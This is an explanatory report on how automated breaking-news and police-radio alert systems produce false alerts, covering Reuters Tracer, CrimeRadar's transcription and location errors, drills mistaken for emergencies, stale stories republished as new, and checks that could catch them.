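# Verification failures when AI systems detect and publish breaking news

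## How an automated news system turns signals into alerts

Automated breaking-news systems monitor streams of information, such as social media posts, police radio, earthquake sensors and company press releases, and send out a short message, called an alert, when something newsworthy seems to have happened. News agencies use the alerts to find stories, traders and corporate security teams use them to react to events, and the public receives them as phone notifications. Engineers call the central task event detection, which means inferring from incoming signals that something has happened. Some services have a journalist or analyst read every alert before it goes out, while others send alerts without human review.

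In July 2026, an AI-generated crime alert in Waco, Texas, reported an officer shooting. Leh (2026), in *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*, reported that the incident was a training exercise and that police were asking residents to verify such alerts. This was a false alert, which is a published alert that describes an event that did not happen or gets a central fact wrong. Software can produce a false alert even when it transcribes every word of a drill correctly, because it can wrongly infer from those words that the event is real. The opposite error is a missed event, in which the system fails to report a real event or holds the report until it is no longer useful.

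### From signal to alert

*Event Detection from Social Media Stream* (Li, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the research, describes a sequence of steps that most of these systems share. The software takes in signals and filters out noise such as spam, advertising and chit-chat. It extracts names, places and links from what remains, then groups signals that seem to be about the same event. The tasks that matter most to a publisher come in a later stage, which varies with the application and can include writing a summary, ranking the event by importance and estimating whether it is true. Then the system sends the alert.

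The system filters posts early because those about a major story can arrive at hundreds or thousands a minute (Zubiaga, 2018, *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering*), more than any newsroom can read. Letting worthless posts through only adds work for later steps, but if the filter discards the only eyewitness post, the system misses the event and no later step can correct that. Designers therefore tend to use a loose filter and rely on stricter checks later.

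Grouping posts by event is difficult. Some methods compare whole posts and cluster the similar ones, while others detect words whose frequency suddenly rises. Clustering often splits one event into several, according to Li and colleagues, and it usually cannot separate two similar events that occur at about the same time. For example, two apartment fires on one evening may appear as a single larger fire. Word-based methods pick up misleading correlations between terms. Detecting only a known type of event, such as earthquakes, is easier because developers can train the system on labelled examples. Developers of a general news system cannot list in advance every type of event it should detect.

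An automated news system needs to score how likely a report is to be true separately from how important it is. A report of an explosion at a government building scores high on importance even if nothing exploded, which is why hoaxers pick such subjects. The system also needs a publishing threshold, the minimum probability of being true that a report must have before the software may send it. Some designs add a human checkpoint, where a person must approve, change or stop the alert.

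### The main kinds of system

Social media monitors perform the whole sequence and have the advantage that many people may post about the same event. Police-radio apps, which transcribe dispatch calls and turn them into notifications, have much less information to work with. One such app, CrimeRadar, wrongly told users of a shooting in downtown Columbia, Missouri, as ABC17 News reported in *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). Another app, Citizen, sent out AI-written alerts with no human review, according to Futurism. Sensor warnings start from an instrument, such as a seismometer or a camera, and involve little or no language until the last step.

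Headline summarisers start with stories that a newsroom has already detected, checked and published. Most of the risk comes from rewriting them, because a shortened sentence can change who did what. Chatbots both find sources and write an answer on request. Text from AI tools can also spread outside news. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) relayed a CNN story about an AI-assisted intelligence report which wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The false claim reached the US military, which came close to intercepting the ship.

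Some news feeds go directly to software, with no human reader. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, markets Reuters news in machine-readable form to financial firms, whose programs can scan it to trade or monitor risk. A downstream system is software that acts on a published alert. It can respond long before a correction arrives, and it will not detect that a headline sounds odd.

### Reuters Tracer, a worked design

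The most fully documented example is Reuters Tracer, which the news agency built to find stories on Twitter. It is no longer in use, but in *Reuters Tracer*, Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2017) described each of its steps and published its error rates, which commercial services seldom do.

Tracer took in about 12 million tweets a day, roughly 2 percent of Twitter's traffic. Half came from a random sample of all public tweets, and half came from a filter that Reuters journalists had put together from 376 keywords and 4,993 accounts. Software then removed about 78 percent of the tweets as noise. The engineers had tuned this step to avoid discarding real news, and it removed less than 1 percent of the tweets it should have kept.

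When Tracer found three tweets with similar content, it grouped them into a small cluster and compared that with its existing clusters. If the new cluster matched none of them, Tracer declared an event. In one week of August 2017, Tracer produced an average of 16,261 clusters a day and rated 6,695 of them as potentially newsworthy. By comparison, Reuters journalists filed 3,360 internal alerts a day and turned 255 of them into stories. The rule as described did not require the three tweets to come from witnesses, and clusters could include retweets.

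The system rated a cluster's importance by combining scores for how closely its tweets resembled the subjects of past news, whether they named people or places that often appear in news, and how many tweets there were. The last score was log(n) / log(500), where n is the number of tweets in the cluster. A new cluster of three scores 0.18, a cluster of 30 scores 0.55, and one of 500 or more scores the maximum of 1. Early tweets count the most because the scale is logarithmic, so going from three tweets to 30 adds as much as going from 30 to 300.

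Tracer gave each cluster a truth score between −1 and 1, using different evidence as the cluster grew. When a cluster had only a few tweets, the software looked for the origin of the claim. If a tweet was a retweet, the original was the source; if it linked to a web page, the page was the source; otherwise the software searched Twitter for the earliest mention. A claim traced to a satirical site such as The Onion would probably get a low score. Once a cluster had grown, the software also considered public reaction. It sorted replies into denials ("this is a hoax"), questions, expressions of support and neutral repetition, and treated them as a debate in which the more credible side won.

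Tracer used an existing tweet as each headline. It picked the one closest to the centre of the cluster, with a penalty for misspellings, stray hashtags and words such as "I" and "you". Because Tracer copied the whole tweet, it could not invent details, but it repeated any errors the tweet contained.

Journalists saw the finished events on a screen, where a row of five dots, coloured from red to green, showed the truth score. Reuters also built automatic feeds that sent events to clients of Eikon, its terminal for financial professionals, without human review. The disaster feed included only fresh events about crises, crime or weather that had a medium or large impact, a precise location and a high truth score. It averaged 101 headlines a day.

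On September 1, 2016, at 09:27:12, that feed carried the headline "Awaiting verification and more news about a reported explosion" at the SpaceX facility in Cape Canaveral. The first Reuters alert followed at 09:35:26, more than eight minutes later. The explosion was real, but the software had published the words of someone still waiting for confirmation as a finished headline. A trading program reading the feed could easily have missed the words "Awaiting verification".

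A system's latency is the time between an event, or its first signal, and the published alert. Most of Tracer's latency came from waiting for evidence, as computing took only about 40 milliseconds from tweet to detected event. During the Las Vegas mass shooting of October 2017, a witness's tweet started a cluster at 1:22 a.m., but the truth score did not reach the disaster feed's publishing threshold until about 1:39. This took about 17 minutes but was still about ten minutes before Reuters reported the shooting at 1:49.

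Across 66 prominent stories, Liu and colleagues found that Tracer was an average of 27 minutes ahead of major news organisations when the event was unexpected. The lead grew to 53 minutes when the first word came from a local source such as a fire department. Journalists were faster on scheduled news, such as election results. The researchers chose the stories from events that had already become major news, so the test measured how quickly Tracer found real events but not how often it picked up false ones just as quickly.

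### What the services do now

Tracer depended on cheap access to tweets, and Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Researchers' use of the data then fell. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024) expect it to fall further, because much of the work from 2024 probably relied on tweets collected before the change.

The newer Reuters tools that staff discuss most start from company announcements. *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025), a published conversation with Reuters staff, describes Fact Genie, a program that scans a press release in under five seconds and suggests alerts. A journalist checks the suggestions and decides whether to publish, and the first alert often goes out within six seconds. Reuters sends about 100,000 business alerts a month. It handles some 100,000 releases a day, so, as in Tracer, a filter drops the irrelevant ones before a language model processes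 the rest. The truth problem differs from Tracer's because a genuine release is good evidence of what the company has announced. The main risks are choosing the wrong fact or wording it badly. If the scan takes nearly five seconds and the alert goes out within six, the journalist has only about a second to compare the suggestion with the release.

In March 2026, Talking Biz News reported remarks by the agency's editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, that Fact Genie now also writes some of the first "urgents", the short stories that follow an alert (Roush, 2026). In July, Roush (2026) quoted a Nieman Lab article reporting that some financial alerts take six to eight seconds. In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Ramachandran, the agency's technology chief, writes, "A fast wrong answer is worse than a slow right one." The essay adds that AI now drafts bullet-point summaries for 94 percent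 of major stories and that journalists remain accountable for the result.

The human role can vary even among one company's products. LSEG's *Spotting the hidden alpha* describes automated News Briefs, which pick up announcements from companies' own websites and give readers the original document to check. It also describes Super Summaries of company earnings, where Reuters journalists and editors oversee every item.

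Dataminr, which more than 1,500 newsrooms use, is closer to Tracer in purpose. Its software processes billions of inputs a day, including images, video and sound, from nearly a million public sources, and Dataminr leaves it to journalists to verify what the alerts report. In 2025 the company added AI agents that write background on an event as it unfolds. SiliconANGLE's *Dataminr expands Intel Agents to bring agentic AI into the physical world* (2025) reported that the agents had been extended from earlier uses to physical events, and Dataminr (2025) called the launch a "fundamental leap forward" for the whole category. The agents also create a new source of error, because an alert about a real fire may now come with several sentences of context, any of which could be wrong.

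Other firms sell verification along with detection. Samdesk's *Real-Time Risk Intelligence Platform* pairs continuous AI detection with analysts who verify around the clock, and Factal's *Break news without breaking the newsroom's bank* offers verification alongside its automatic signals. Alerts also pass from one service to another. Samdesk takes in alerts from Citizen, and Police Magazine reported in 2026 that Samdesk now powers the public safety alerts of ZeroEyes, which is known for spotting threats on camera footage. A customer who sees the same shooting on both Citizen and ZeroEyes may therefore be seeing two alerts based on the same signal.

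Buyers comparing these products will find plenty of figures for speed and scale. Dataminr's product page gives the number of its inputs, sources and newsrooms, but not the share of its alerts that turn out to be true.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are true, and recall is the share of real events that it reports. Suppose a city has ten serious fires in a month, and a service sends eight fire alerts, six of them true. Its precision is six out of eight, or 75 percent, and its recall is six out of ten, or 60 percent. Raising the publishing threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because some true reports never gather enough evidence to pass.

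The right balance between precision and recall depends on the user. Zubiaga describes a tool that sorted Twitter users into types to help journalists find sources, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of only 0.32. Its makers thought the low recall was acceptable because a reporter needs only a few dependable sources. Missing two thirds of nearby shootings would be unacceptable for a service that promises to warn people of every one.

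Recall is also hard to measure, because someone has to know what happened. To test a Tracer feed for supply-chain managers, two news experts listed 74 events in the Philippines over two months. The feed found 50 of them, a recall of 67.5 percent, with a precision of 94.3 percent. It also found 12 real events that the experts had missed. On general news, Tracer caught about 70 percent of a week's headlines from Reuters, the Associated Press and CNN. Two editors judged that half of the disaster feed's headlines deserved a story. They were judging news value, so a true report of a minor accident would have failed the test.

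Liu and colleagues tested Tracer's truth score on a sample of 100 clusters that the software had rated as news. Two annotators checked whether each was true. The score already had a precision of 0.98 when the clusters held only three tweets. However, 99 percent of the stories in the sample were true, so a program that labeled every story true would have had a precision of 0.99. The result is therefore almost no evidence that the score could tell a true story from a false one. The annotators also replaced any cluster they could not decide on, which removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

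A second sample, of stories with more local interest, is more informative. In that sample, 91 percent of all stories were true, compared with 96 percent of those the early score accepted, so the score helped somewhat to screen out false stories.

The researchers also checked 100 clusters that Tracer had flagged as rumours. At the three-tweet stage, only about 63 percent of them were false, so more than a third of the reports would have been wrongly discarded if a system had deleted everything flagged. But falsehoods were rare in the other two samples, so the flagged group contained far more of them than an ordinary batch of stories would. The flag was therefore useful for choosing which reports a person should check, but not reliable enough for discarding them automatically. Tracer also failed to flag 25 to 35 percent of clusters about well-known fake stories from the 2016 US election.

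### Why rare events produce so many false alerts

The base rate is the share of all examined signals that are true events of a given kind. It was so high in the Tracer sample that an uninformative test looked excellent. For shootings on police radio, the base rate is very low, which makes a good detector look terrible.

In a hypothetical example, an app listens to 10,000 radio clips a day, two of which concern real shootings. The software catches 95 percent of real shootings and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all other clips. On an average day, it will catch 1.9 real shootings and wrongly flag about ten of the other 9,998 clips. Subscribers therefore get roughly ten false alerts for every two true ones, a precision of about 16 percent.

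In general, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of non-events wrongly flagged:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software in this example classifies 99.9 percent of clips correctly, but a program that never sent an alert would classify 99.98 percent correctly. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects precision.

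| Change to the example | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| Software catches every real shooting | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Wrong flags fall from 0.1% to 0.01% | 1.9 | 1 | 66% |
| 20 real shootings a day instead of 2 | 19 | 10 | 66% |

Perfect recall hardly improves precision. Cutting wrong flags by 90% helps a great deal, but a third of the alerts are still false. For nine alerts in ten to be true, the software could wrongly flag only about one clip in 47,000. As the last row shows, precision can collapse when a system moves to a new place, even if the code stays the same. An app tested in a large, violent city will be much less precise in a quiet town.

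Older research gave designers little warning of this. A survey by Li and colleagues explains that the early evaluation programme for event detection assumed a clean stream of newswire stories, where every document was news. Its standard score combined missed events with the rate of false alarms but left out precision. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent looks excellent by that measure. Social media and police radio consist mostly of things that are not news, and the survey recommends measuring both precision and recall for such sources.

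The calculation also spreads errors evenly over the day, but real errors come in clusters. A police drill can fill an hour of radio with clips that all sound like a shooting, and a second or third clip from the same channel would seem to confirm the first. An app might send few false alerts for a week and then dozens in one morning.

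## Checking that a signal describes a real, current event in the right place

A system can misreport events even when everyone on the radio is honest. It may mistake a police drill for a real emergency, mistranscribe a word, assign a real event to the wrong town, or treat an old event as new. These errors usually leave evidence that a program can check, such as a channel number or a date, but every check delays reports or discards some true ones.

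Many of the recent cases involve CrimeRadar, a free app that uses AI to summarise incidents from police radio across the United States. In December 2025 BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, reported false alerts from the app in Ohio, Colorado, Missouri, Oregon, Tennessee and Texas. The company apologised for the distress it had caused. It also acknowledged "serious transcription issues", according to Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation*, which covers a later complaint against it. In the forum thread *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, Enforcer52, a Texas volunteer who supplies radio audio online, complained that the software still mangled the calls.

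CrimeRadar does not appear to have published an error rate. Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* comes closest to providing a count. It looked at one Wednesday in February 2026, when the app posted about 60 reports for the area around Longmont, Colorado. One described an apartment fire that the city had no record of. Others accurately summarised medical calls, an assault and a fire in a highway median. The one apparent error suggests a rate of at least about 2 percent, but nobody checked all 60 reports, so it is unclear how much higher the rate might be.

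The accurate reports are the main argument for the app. The Athol Daily News reported that it gave a largely correct account of a disturbance in a convenience store in Greenfield, Massachusetts, in July 2026. CrimeRadar told the newspaper that users say the app gives them peace of mind and helps them avoid trouble. Its App Store page, TownTalk Labs' *CrimeRadar by TownTalk*, shows 4.9 stars out of 5 from 50,000 ratings. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because users can easily judge whether an alert came quickly but most can't find out whether it was true.

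False alerts also take up the time of people who handle real emergencies. A dispatch supervisor in Greenfield told the Athol Daily News that residents who call to check an app's report can tie up dispatchers.

### Misheard speech

In 2025 the crime app Citizen misreported a "motor vehicle accident" as a "murder vehicle accident". 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reported that staff added context from later radio clips only after users had received the alert.

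CrimeRadar made a similar mistake in Bend, Oregon, where an officer was attending "Shop with a Cop", a holiday event where officers take children toy shopping. Tangermann reports in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* that the app interpreted the name as "shot with a cop" and suggested that someone had shot an officer. The Athol Daily News noted that the radio traffic also concerned a "man down" alarm. The misheard phrase therefore fitted the rest of the traffic. The recording is murky, but a human listener can make out the right words.

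On April 10, 2026, the app falsely reported a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary, a Missouri school with about 320 students, according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids*. The local sheriff published the company's explanation in *Statement from CrimeRadar regarding false report at Mt. Vernon Elementary School* (DeLay, 2026). The company said its software had transcribed "show me out at", a routine phrase officers use to tell dispatchers where they are, as "shooting at".

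Engineers usually measure transcription errors by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. "Shot with a cop" has one wrong word in four, an error rate of 25 percent, which is good for a transcript of police radio.

In *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected human transcripts of 46 hours of Chicago police radio, about 62,000 transmissions, and tested speech models on part of the audio. Used as supplied, the best models got roughly half the words wrong. Training one of them further on the Chicago recordings cut its error rate to 27.3 percent, and to about 30 percent in two dispatch zones left out of the training.

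People also found the recordings hard to transcribe. The professional transcribers' versions differed from those of other annotators by a median of 25.9 percent, and about 13 percent of transmissions contained a stretch that someone marked as unintelligible. These figures are not directly comparable with the software's, because some of the disagreement came from spelling and the people heard much longer stretches of audio than the software processed. Still, a system would have to outperform trained listeners to transcribe this material almost perfectly.

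Later speech recognition models still make many errors on police audio. In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on recordings from Baltimore. The average error rate was 48 percent for an older version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, 60 percent for its successor, and 68 percent for the third model. The errors also skewed toward police vocabulary. The older Whisper often missed "10", "4" and "9", which officers combine into codes such as 10-31 for a crime in progress, and "Adam", which stands for the letter A. Further training on Baltimore recordings left a similar bias.

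Molloy and colleagues partly address this problem by using a small set of human transcripts to correct the word counts for a large archive. This helps researchers estimate how often officers in one district mention property crime. It doesn't help verify a single alert, because it corrects an average and doesn't identify which clips the software transcribed incorrectly.

Speech models sometimes hallucinate, which means they write fluent text with no basis in the audio. They can do this even when nobody has spoken, which matters on channels full of static. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that even strong speech models produced text for more than 25 percent of test files that contained only noise.

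*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a fix that alters Whisper's internal activity to make it more likely to classify audio as silence. Applying the fix to every clip reduced the average rate of invented transcripts from 31 percent to about 2 percent. A gentler version, applied only when Whisper's output already suggests there is no speech, left the rate at nearly 4 percent but discarded less real speech. For an alert service, the gentler version may be the better choice despite its extra errors, because discarded speech could include a faint call for help.

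#### Transcription confidence

The check that takes the least computation uses numbers the speech model has already produced. Whisper outputs the probability it assigned to its words, a measure of how repetitive the text is, and the probability that the clip contains no speech. A system can hold alerts with poor values without delaying the rest.

The values are a poor guide to hallucination. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested them in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* on recordings of company earnings calls, where annotators had found invented text in about 24 percent of Whisper's transcripts. A detector that used only Whisper's own values had an F1 score of 23.6 percent. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100 percent only when both are perfect.

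A detector that examined the model's internal activity did much better, with 68 percent precision and 63 percent recall, but it still missed more than a third of the transcripts with invented text. Nearly all the inventions that every method missed were single small words such as "was". Earnings calls also have much cleaner audio than police radio. Low confidence is therefore a reason to hold an alert, but publishing one requires more than high confidence, because a model could assign high confidence to "shot with a cop", which is ordinary English.

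#### A second transcription

Running a different speech model on the same clip gives better evidence, because two models are less likely to make the same mistake. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) used a panel of independent models to look for errors in the official transcripts of a test set. It counted a suspected error wherever every model disagreed with the transcript, and found 1,113 in 745 clips. But models trained on similar recordings tend to make similar mistakes, and an unclear clip can lead all of them to the same common phrase, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems.

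The second model does not have to process every clip. *Auto Review* (2025), which deals with phone calls, sends a correction model only the sentences that contain important facts, with several possible transcripts of each. A radio service could do the same for clips that seem to contain words such as "shot", "shooter" or "explosion".

The hypothetical app from the previous section flags about 12 of its 10,000 daily clips and is wrong about ten of them. If a second transcription removed eight of the ten false flags, but also a tenth of the real shootings that the app had caught, precision would rise from 16 percent to about 46 percent. The app would miss a real shooting every three or four days instead of about every ten. The second transcription would add little delay, since nearly all the Chicago transmissions lasted less than ten seconds and the second model would have only a dozen clips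 a day to check. A designer who cannot accept the extra missed shootings can have a person listen when the two transcripts disagree.

#### A list of local jargon

Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the Athol Daily News that radio speech is harder to recognise "unless somebody has taught the system, very carefully, the vocabulary". Srivastava and colleagues gave their professional transcribers a list of Chicago street names and police jargon. A speech model can use such a list too. The list for Bend would include "Shop with a Cop", and the list for Missouri would include "show me out at".

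Some dispatch terms need a definition as well as a spelling. In Boulder, Colorado, the CrimeRadar app reported that an ambulance had taken a firefighter to hospital and that the firefighter's condition "was not disclosed". No Boulder firefighter was injured that day. Firehouse reported that the app had apparently mistranscribed "fire rider", the dispatchers' term for a firefighter who travels in an ambulance to care for the patient. Even a perfect transcript might not have prevented the error, because a program without a definition of the term could still have identified the rider as the injured person. The list of terms should therefore be given to the program that writes the summary as well as the one that transcribes the speech.

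A jargon list adds almost no delay, but someone has to compile one for each agency and keep it current. The list can also cause the opposite mistake, since a system biased toward "Shop with a Cop" in December may transcribe that phrase when an officer says "shot". To limit that risk, the system can hold the alert and recheck the audio when a listed phrase appears, instead of replacing the words automatically.

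After the Mount Vernon alert, CrimeRadar said it had updated its audio processing and strengthened verification for incidents involving schools and firearms. On April 27, 17 days later, the app garbled the name of a person at the town hall in Orange, Massachusetts, into "shooter at Town Hall". The neighbouring police department phoned to ask about an active shooting. According to CrimeRadar, the report did not meet its criteria for escalating "high-stakes incidents". A rule based on building type will always leave some buildings out, so it would be safer to apply the strictest checks to any claim of an active shooting, regardless of location.

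### Real radio traffic, wrong place

Late in 2025, the CrimeRadar app falsely told users that someone had shot a 17-year-old in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 a.m. ABC17 News reported that the app had transcribed radio traffic from Randolph, Jackson and Perry counties, and from a "Genevieve County" that was probably Ste. Genevieve County, none of which Columbia's police cover. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* noted that Jackson County is in the Kansas City area and Perry County is in the southeast of the state, so the alert combined calls from places hours apart by road. Neither report establishes whether anyone was shot in those counties that morning.

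This kind of error is easy to make because of how the audio reaches the app. Much of it comes from volunteers who put local radio traffic on Broadcastify, a website whose founder says it has licensed its content to CrimeRadar. Older feeds often carry several channels in one stream, so police, fire and ambulance calls from different incidents can play one after another. A program that treats neighbouring clips as one conversation will combine these calls.

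Volunteers described the results in *CrimeRadar*, a discussion started by KD0FEO. One had seen the app assign calls from three other Texas counties to San Jacinto County and merge separate incidents into one. Another had noticed the same faults in NewsBreak, a second app licensed to use Broadcastify's audio, and wrote that it had trouble locating calls on numbered county roads, which are common in rural areas. These complaints come from annoyed users and don't establish how often the errors occur, but the users know the feeds well, and the fault they describe fits what happened in Columbia.

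A system can prevent much of this by keeping each channel separate and recording which agency uses it and what area it covers. The Baltimore recordings that Molloy and colleagues studied are labeled with the channel, district and starting time. Software can use such labels to compare the place named in an alert with the area the channel serves. This check would have rejected the Columbia alert, because none of the channels involved belonged to Columbia.

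Officers' call signs can also help confirm the location. In Chicago, "fourteen twelve" identifies the unit that patrols beat 1412, so the software can check whether the speaker normally works near the address in the alert. It should only join clips from different channels if they share something specific, such as a street address or a unit number, and not just a word like "shooting".

CrimeRadar says it automatically verifies addresses. If this only means checking that an address exists, it will catch a misspelled street but not a real street in the wrong town, and many towns share street names such as Main Street. The check also needs an address, and the audio linked to the app's post about the apartment fire in Longmont did not mention a location. Software can guard against this by tracing every place name in a draft alert to words in the transcript or to the record for the channel. If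 it finds neither, it should remove the place or hold the alert.

Looking up a channel takes a fraction of a second, so the main drawback of these checks is that they can miss real events. Police chase cars over county lines, fire crews help neighbouring towns, and state police channels cover large areas. A strict rule would block true reports in all these cases. A looser rule would accept places in neighbouring areas, but require a clearly spoken address or a report on the local channel before accepting anywhere farther away.

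Using separate channels can also reduce coverage. Where volunteers supply only a mixed feed, the service must either leave the town out or accept a higher risk of combining unrelated calls.

### Exercises and tests

On January 30, 2026, residents of Frederick, Colorado, received an alert about a "commercial blaze" downtown. Someone sitting in the building replied on Facebook that nothing was happening. The local fire district explained that firefighters had been simulating a structure fire and that an app had mistaken their radio traffic for a real one. The district could not confirm which app sent the alert, but Firehouse found a CrimeRadar post about a fire in downtown Frederick.

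Checking the transcription and location does little to catch a drill. The false report of an injured officer in Waco, Texas, involved a further error. A police spokesperson told Leh that the app had merged traffic from a secondary radio channel with traffic from the main one. As a result, talk from a training exercise appeared alongside real police calls.

The obvious remedy is to ignore the channels crews train on, and CrimeRadar has apparently done some of this. A contributor to Enforcer52's thread reported seeing no alerts from two types of police channel after being told that the app had blocked them. KD0FEO, whose Minnesota county had two false alerts from fire exercises in one week, asked in the same thread whether the block also covered fire channels, but did not get a clear answer.

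Blocking tactical channels, which carry talk among the people at a scene, adds no delay, but crews also use them during real fires and police operations. A system that ignores them will usually still detect an incident, because dispatchers normally send crews out on the main channel first, but it will miss details such as whether anyone is trapped. A less drastic rule would be to use tactical channels only to add detail to incidents already dispatched on the main channel. A simulated fire with no dispatch call would then not produce an alert. The software must match the address or the units in the two sets of messages, or it will repeat the Waco error and attach a drill to an unrelated call.

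Spoken markers such as "this is a drill", "exercise" and "simulated" are useful too, but an instructor may say them only once, at the beginning. Software that judges each clip separately will then process forty minutes of convincing emergency traffic with no marker in it. The system has to store the marker and apply it to later clips on that channel until someone announces the end of the exercise or a set time runs out. While the marker applies, the system could miss a real emergency on the same channel. It can reduce that risk by still accepting incidents that dispatchers announce on the main channel, and by checking for phrases that crews use to break off an exercise, such as "this is not a drill".

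If services do not prevent false alerts themselves, agencies may restrict access to their radio traffic. The Frederick fire district plans to train on a channel that does not air publicly. Another contributor to KD0FEO's thread, from Florida, wrote that false alerts had led five local agencies to look into encrypting their radio, which they had previously opposed. Encryption would stop both true and false alerts based on those agencies' radio traffic.

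Test messages cause the same problem in written news. Between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m. on October 10, 2017, Dow Jones Newswires sent its clients headlines announcing that Google would buy Apple for $9 billion. Dow Jones had been testing its technology and blamed a technical error for the release. Apple's share price rose briefly before Dow Jones told clients to disregard the headlines.

Anyone who read the full text could tell the story was a joke, because it traced the deal to the will of Steve Jobs, who had died in 2011. A trading program had less evidence of this, because the headlines came from a reliable company over its usual feed and used the standard language of a takeover.

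A news service can prevent such errors by running its test system with no connection to the live one. It can also label every message with its status. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for emergency warnings, requires such a label, with values that include "Actual", "Exercise" and "Test". A receiving program can then discard any message not labeled "Actual" without interpreting its text. The label adds no delay, but it works only if the sender sets it correctly, and a test sent on the live system may well be labeled "Actual".

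A plausibility check gives the receiver some protection in that case. Apple was worth about $800 billion at the time, so the supposed price was roughly 1 percent of its value. A program that compared the two numbers could have held the headline within milliseconds. It would also hold some true but surprising headlines, such as one reporting the sale of a failing bank for far less than its last market price, and waiting for a person to review these could be expensive.

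### Old events taken as new

In the autumn of 2025, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, sent residents of Boulder a false alert about an active shooter at a federal facility. People called the dispatch centre while police tried to find out what was happening. The alert came from Nextdoor's supplier, Samdesk, and a police spokesperson told Firehouse that Samdesk's AI had taken the information from an old online post. Nextdoor has since added further verification for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires, and has given local agencies access to a map of its alerts so they can flag mistakes.

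A system can avoid mistaking an old story for a current one by storing three times for every report: when the event happened, when someone published the report, and when the software found it. All three may fall within a minute of each other for an eyewitness post about a fire, but the software may find an old story years after the event and its publication. The system can still make this mistake if the software does not know one of the dates and uses the current time instead.

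That happened to United Airlines in September 2008. The *Chicago Tribune* had reported in December 2002 that the airline's parent company was filing for bankruptcy. United left bankruptcy in 2006, but the story remained in the archive of a sister newspaper, the South Florida *Sun-Sentinel*. Early on Sunday, September 7, 2008, a link to it appeared in a list of popular business stories on the *Sun-Sentinel*'s website. According to the Tribune Company, which owned both papers, so few people were reading at that hour that a single visit was enough to put it there.

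Google's news software followed the link. The old article did not show its original date, but the page around it showed the current date, and Google News listed the bankruptcy as new. On Monday an employee of an investment research firm found the story in a Google search and sent a summary to users of Bloomberg's financial terminals. United's shares fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, before Nasdaq halted trading. They recovered most of the loss that day and closed at just under $11.

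Checking the date could have stopped the story at two steps. When Google's software could not find a publication date in the article, it should have left the date blank and delayed the listing. The researcher who passed the story on could have looked for United's own announcement, since airlines file for bankruptcy in public court. Comparing the story with past news would have been even more reliable, because the text was nearly identical to an article almost six years old.

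Facebook's notice about an explosion in Bangkok was a more confusing case because part of it was true. On December 27, 2016, the company's Safety Check feature, which lets people near a disaster tell their friends they are safe, announced "The Explosion in Bangkok, Thailand". A lone protester had thrown small explosives at a government building, but the notice linked to a website that had used BBC footage of the August 2015 Erawan Shrine bombing, which killed 20 people. Readers who followed the link could easily have thought another deadly attack was under way.

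Facebook replied that a trusted outside company had confirmed an incident before the feature came on. That confirmation covered the explosion, but not the article that Facebook's software attached. A system needs to check the date of every source it shows to readers, including any it adds after deciding that the event is real.

Even earthquake alerts, which should be the easiest to date because they begin as structured data, can present an old event as new. On June 21, 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara, California, that had happened in 1925. The newspaper's Quakebot program writes short stories from notices by the US Geological Survey, the federal agency that monitors earthquakes. A researcher had been correcting the historic earthquake's location in a database, and the change caused the agency's software to send a notice as if for a new one.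 The notice was dated June 29, 2025, exactly a century after the real event and eight years in the future.

One line of code would have been enough to catch this:

0 ≤ time now − time of event ≤ maximum age

For an earthquake service, the maximum age might be an hour. The 2025 date fails because it gives the event a negative age, and the correct date of 1925 would have failed because the event was far too old. The test takes no noticeable time and rejects almost no current earthquakes from a live feed, since instruments record when the ground shook.

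Requiring a stated event time works badly on social media. Someone who sees a shooting will write "they're shooting at the mall" and leave out the date, so the system would discard the earliest eyewitness reports. The best substitute is the time at which the platform received the post. This shows that the post is recent but not that the event is, because people repost old videos and screenshots. The software therefore has to look for earlier copies, as Tracer did when it searched Twitter for the first mention of a claim. The search usually takes seconds, and it may find nothing only because the older copy has been deleted.

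A system can also report the wrong time for a real event. CrimeRadar's largely accurate report about the shop in Greenfield put the incident at 6:32 p.m., although the emergency call had come in at 9:32. The three-hour gap matches the difference between Eastern and Pacific time, so a faulty conversion is the likely explanation. If a system rejected anything more than an hour old, the same error would have made it suppress a true alert. Storing every time in Coordinated Universal Time, the worldwide reference, and converting it only for display avoids the problem.

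Comparing a new report with past events covers many of the cases where the date is missing or wrong. Before publishing, the software searches an archive for earlier reports of the same kind of event at the same place and looks for matching sentences, pictures or casualty figures. The search adds perhaps a second. It would probably have found the 2002 bankruptcy story and the footage from the Erawan Shrine, but the archive may not include small local incidents.

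Some events do happen twice, however. Earthquakes have aftershocks, and US Airways filed for bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2004. A program that deleted every report resembling an old one would have missed the second filing. The system should instead hold such a report until it finds a fact that could only come from a new event, such as a new court case number or a seismometer reading from the last few minutes.

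## Weighing sources and counting independent confirmations

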